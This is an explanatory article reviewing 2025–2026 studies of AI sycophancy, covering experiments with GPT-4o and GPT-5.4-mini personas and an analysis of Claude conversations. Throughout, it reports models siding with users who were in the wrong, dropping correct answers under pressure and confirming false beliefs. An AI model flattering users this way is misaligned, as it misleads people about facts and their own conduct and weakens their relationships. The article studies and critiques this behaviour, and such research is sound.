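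The participants were acting out a situation, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully or more confusedly. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The trial therefore doesn't measure the error rate of current chatbots. But it shows that a model given all the facts can score far higher than the people who use it, so developers need to measure both separately.

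## Advice that users approve of but that may harm them

OpenAI explained how a flattering version of GPT-4o passed its tests in April 2025. Answering the separate question of whether flattery leaves people worse off requires measuring something besides their approval, such as how they treat a friend after a quarrel. Researchers have since tried to do this in three sets of experiments and a large analysis of real conversations.

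### Taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 Americans. They studied *social sycophancy*, meaning approval of the user's actions, views or self-image, as opposed to agreement with a factual claim. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user and flatters them at the same time.

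Two of the experiments used imagined dilemmas. The researchers took four posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the poster was in the wrong. In all four cases, readers had blamed the poster, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants imagined being the poster and read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to blame them, using the Reddit readers' arguments but keeping its own style.

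In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version of the model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had hidden instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". These instructions appear in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title.

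Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been, how good the advice was and how likely they were to ask the same source again. The researchers measured willingness to repair the relationship by averaging responses to three statements, which said that the participant should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeing reply compared with the disapproving one, in points on the scale.

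| | Imagined dilemma, first experiment | Imagined dilemma, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Chance would not easily explain any of these differences. For the real conflicts, people rated the agreeing model's answers about 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more inclined to use that model again, but they were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. This implies an average willingness of about 4.9 with the disapproving model and 4.4 with the agreeing one, so the average participant still leaned slightly towards making amends after the flattering conversation.

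The experiments compared a model that sided with users with one that disapproved of their actions. Without a neutral version, the experiments can't show how much of the difference arose because the agreeing model made people more stubborn and how much because the disapproving one made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval.

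In the second experiment, a model wrote all the replies, but the researchers also told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants trusted the source more and rated its advice higher, but they did not differ significantly from the others in how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Telling users that advice comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them much. Some participants described the model that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair".

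### How often models side with the user

These effects matter more if ordinary products behave like the agreeing model. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers had endorsed the writer's actions 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. In 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of the actions in statements describing harmful conduct, such as lying and forging a signature.

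The paper's best-known figure, that models affirm users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, though the paper gives no human answers for the third set. The rates for the advice requests and harmful statements leave out every reply that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For the advice requests, 885 replies from a typical model remained, fewer than a third of the total.

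The result for the Reddit posts is ambiguous for a different reason. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the author half the time. The rate of 51 per cent could therefore reflect flattery or poor moral judgement. Verdicts on posts whose authors readers had supported would help distinguish these, because a flattering model would agree with nearly all of those authors and one choosing at random with only half. The advice requests are better evidence of a bias towards approval, since the models' rate there was far above both the human rate and chance.

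### Three weeks of agreement

This work lacked a neutral model and relied on single conversations. A team that included Cheng and Lee addressed both gaps in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reported five studies with 3,075 Americans. In the longest, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to four groups. One group talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, another to a neutral version that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a third to a challenging version that questioned the user's views. The fourth group had no AI.

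People in the first three groups held 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose their topics from a list weighted towards questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Because of this weighting, differences between the versions were easier to detect, but everyday chatbot use probably has a smaller effect.

Each week participants rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions. The average was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the model had no effect.

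This doesn't show that anyone's satisfaction fell. The people without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, so they provide no weekly ratings for comparison. The sycophantic model may have made people less happy with their friends, or the neutral one may have encouraged them to have better conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues had also listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. The sycophantic and neutral groups didn't differ significantly on three of the four main outcomes: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and having an inflated view of oneself.

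The fourth main outcome was whom participants would rather ask for advice. People in both groups still preferred friends and family to their chatbot, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group. People in that group also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a difference of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

Ibrahim and colleagues think this explains the lower satisfaction, because friends seem less understanding compared with a chatbot that always understands. Their shorter experiments fit this explanation. In one, 592 people each had a single conversation about a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral model. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and felt less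 need to discuss it further. A test with 1,099 people did not support another possible explanation, that the model turned people against their friends by taking their side in quarrels. One sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral one did.

### What people choose when they can compare

In the last of the five studies, 500 people described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with each of the three versions, which were unlabelled and in random order. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the one in three expected by chance.

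People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than everyone else to say that their choice had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that it was the easiest to talk to. People mentioned useful advice about equally often whichever version they had chosen, so usefulness doesn't explain why the sycophantic version won, though its supporters didn't necessarily think its advice was worse. 45 per cent preferred one of the other versions, and those who chose the challenging one tended to praise its objectivity. A company that gave everyone the most popular version would be giving nearly half of these people a version they hadn't chosen.

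Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people rate a more candid model when they have no alternative to compare it with. They used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini four personas:

- *Objective* put accuracy ahead of agreement, pointed out weak reasoning and changed its position only for a good reason, while staying respectful.
- *Baseline* had no instructions about persona.
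- *Soft-sycophantic* supported the user's view and disagreed only gently.
- *Hard-sycophantic* agreed with the user even when this meant getting facts wrong.

The four personas each answered 53 to 54 per cent of ordinary knowledge questions correctly, but they differed when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the personas about three policy proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Another 198 people wrote two complaint emails, received feedback from one persona and revised their drafts.

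The satisfaction figures in the table are each persona's rating minus the objective persona's, on a five-point scale. The satisfaction and confidence figures come from the policy discussions. The writing score runs from 0 to 5.

| Persona | Correct answers after pressure | Lead in satisfaction | Discussions that lowered confidence | Gain in writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | 13.9% | 0.34 |
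| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.64 | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.47 | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.52 | 9.7% | 0.24 |

Participants also found the objective persona less respectful than the others (3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one), although it had been instructed to be respectful. They trusted it less than the baseline (an average of 3.73, compared with 4.26). The baseline and the two sycophantic personas did not differ significantly in respect, satisfaction or trust. One likely reason is that the baseline was already agreeable. On three standard tests, its answers matched the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral.

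The accuracy figures come from simulated conversations about facts, while the participants discussed policies that reasonable people disagree about, so the lower ratings don't mean that people knowingly preferred errors. They may have objected to how the objective persona expressed disagreement.

People changed their minds in about 37 per cent of discussions, and the personas had little effect on that rate. Those who talked to the objective persona moved 0.36 points further towards opposing the proposals than those who talked to the baseline, but this does not show whether their new opinions were better. Their odds of ending a discussion less confident were also about five times as high as the baseline group's (confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6), though the overall comparison of the four personas narrowly missed statistical significance. Losing some confidence in a disputed opinion may be good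 for a person, so this result can't be counted as a harm or a benefit without more information.

The quality of the final emails is closer to an outcome measure. People with the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but a language model that graded the emails without knowing the persona found no significant difference in quality. The confidence interval for the objective persona compared with the baseline was 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better. Feedback from any persona raised scores by only 0.30 points on average, so the study could have missed a difference more than half that size. An email about the wrong headphones may also be too easy a task for candid criticism to help much.

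### Approval in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025, rather than conversations on topics assigned in an experiment. Several of the researchers worked for Anthropic or the University of Toronto.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these results. It has three forms:

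- *Reality distortion potential*, when the model may give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that a government agency is following them.
- *Value judgement distortion potential*, when the user hands moral judgements to the model, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion potential*, when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner in a break-up.

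Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated the rest. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
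| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. Users usually asked the model for a verdict or script and seldom objected to what it gave them. In cases of reality distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement with something the user already believed.

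The researchers also looked for *actualised* disempowerment, meaning signs in the conversation that the potential disempowerment had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs. In another 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have taken actions that conflicted with their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and later told Claude "it wasn't me".

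To compare these signs with approval, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations. The share was below average when users had acted on distorted values or on advice that conflicted with their values, but it remained above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

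If this pattern is real, thumbs-up ratings can eventually reflect a bad decision once the user recognises it as bad, but not a false belief that the user still holds.

However, part of the pattern comes from how Sharma and colleagues identified these cases. Signs of distorted action included statements of regret, and, as they point out, people who have just expressed regret will give fewer thumbs-up. For false beliefs, the bias runs toward more thumbs-up, because the signs included statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to praise for the model. A fairer test would identify harm from a source other than the user's comments and then look at the ratings.

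### How far to trust the classification

The rates depend on a language model's reading of each conversation. More than 95 per cent of Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human rating on the four-level scale from none to severe. This standard is lenient, because a classifier that rated every conversation as mild would meet it for all but the severe ones.

False alarms also distort a count much more when the thing being counted is rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those errors alone would make up 0.05 per cent of conversations, about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent that the study found. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, which lowers the count. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture and should not be used for precise estimates.

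The rated sample was large, but it contained only conversations that users chose to rate, and Anthropic warns that people are more likely to rate unusually good or bad ones. Also, at the rate found in the main sample, 500,000 conversations would include only about 90 actualised cases of distorted action, though the real number may have been higher because the rated sample had a different mix of conversations.

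Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of something other than the part that worried the researchers. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The study examined each conversation separately and did not follow users afterwards, so the actualised cases would not include someone who took Claude's advice, regretted it a month later and never mentioned it.

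Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favoured disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used best-of-n sampling to select the answers that the reward model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained the reward model to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may be why it didn't share the bias in users' ratings. But it didn't reduce disempowering answers much either, so any improvement would have to come from another part of the training.

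### Short studies and stated intentions

Cheng and colleagues asked people how they felt about a quarrel straight after one conversation, but such feelings can change overnight. Ibrahim's three-week study partly addresses this concern. Participants' stronger inclination to ask the chatbot for advice appeared early and lasted throughout, although the model kept no memory of earlier conversations. They also felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic model. But three weeks is too short to show whether the 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction would widen or disappear over a year.

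Most of the results are also about what people felt or intended. The best evidence of behaviour in Cheng's experiments is the messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75 per cent of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent after an agreeing one. Writing an apology takes more commitment than answering a survey question, but the paper describes this task only for the imagined dilemmas, so participants had nobody to send the message to.

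Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect on reported behaviour. People in the sycophantic group said they spent as much time with others as people in the neutral group did. The two groups also reported no difference in emotional well-being over the three weeks. The conversations in Sharma's study do include real actions, such as ending a relationship, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell what those users would have done without Claude.

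The experiments therefore show that agreement changes what people say about themselves and others soon afterwards. To find out whether it changes how they treat one another, researchers could contact the participants a few weeks later and ask whether they had apologised. If everyone consented, the researchers could also ask the other person.

### Who judges a user's interest

The developers in METR's first trial felt faster while their work took longer, and timing the work could show that they were wrong. There is no comparable measure of who is right in a quarrel, so when Cheng and colleagues treat a lower willingness to apologise as a harm, they assume that apologising would have been right.

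For the imagined dilemmas, that assumption rests on the judgement of Reddit readers. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments had established a causal effect but questioned how to interpret it. According to a blog that quotes the letter (Simanaitis Says, 2026), one question was about using highly rated online comments and expert responses as the human standard. Cheng and colleagues conceded in their published response that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, editor, assistant and neutral outsider, and expect a different amount of agreement from each. Their paper also reports that the results for the Reddit posts held up with judgements from paid crowd workers.

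The problem is greater for the 800 real conflicts, where nobody knew who had been at fault. The disapproving model told all its users, presumably including some whom the other person had bullied or cheated, that they had behaved badly. For those users, being less willing to apologise would be an improvement. The experiment can't show which model left people with a more accurate view of their own conduct.

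The experiment assigned each person a model at random, so chance influenced whether they came away thinking they had been right. People then gave higher ratings to the model that sided with them. Whether or not someone should have apologised, a rating that depends this much on whose side the model took is a poor guide to the quality of its advice.

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment in terms of the user's values, to try to avoid imposing their own. They accept that deferring to someone else's judgement is often reasonable, and argue that a model which replaces a user's values with "good" ones would also disempower that user. On this view, regret is strong evidence of harm because the user is the one complaining, though people can regret a decision that was sensible at the time.

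This approach doesn't work for false beliefs, because the people who hold them don't complain. Somebody else has to decide that the belief is false. Judging a fact is less intrusive than judging how a person should live. A company can train its model not to confirm, without evidence, that a user's neighbours are spying on them, without taking a position on whether the user should move house. If the company refused to judge facts as well, it would count the users its product had misled most among its most satisfied.

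Ibrahim's study is the least open to the charge of paternalism because it relies on participants' own reports, not a researcher's idea of a good friendship. Participants felt better after talking to the sycophantic model than to the neutral one, and they were less satisfied with their social lives. Lower satisfaction isn't always a harm, though, since a person whose friends listen badly might be right to expect more of them.

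### Warmth and agreement

Feeling understood has value in itself. In another of Ibrahim's studies, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. Those who used the sycophantic version reported about half a standard deviation more emotional support and nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation more recognition of their strengths, but they did not report getting more practical advice. A chatbot's support may compete with better support from friends, but a user who has nobody to talk to may have no such alternative. In Sharma's analysis, the user's other sources of support had collapsed in about a quarter of the conversations with heavy reliance on Claude.

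Companies could keep this benefit if warmth can be separated from agreement, which Cheng's first experiment tested. The researchers wrote each verdict in two styles, one informal and friendly and the other neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship or how highly they rated the advice, but the verdict affected all three. A developer can therefore keep a friendly tone without making people more certain they are right. But the friendly tone didn't make up for an unwelcome verdict, so a warm and candid model may still get lower ratings than a warm and agreeable one.

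Separating warmth from sycophancy may be harder in training than in a single edited reply. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an earlier paper by three of them, titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

Naveed and Fain's results suggest that a company could at least remove the most extreme agreement with little loss of user satisfaction. The hard-sycophantic persona abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure, yet people were no more satisfied with it than with the baseline, which kept most of its correct answers. People were less satisfied with the objective persona than with the baseline. Naveed and Fain tested nothing between those two, and because their prompts changed tone and agreement together, they couldn't tell whether a more tactful objective persona would have satisfied people as much as the baseline did.
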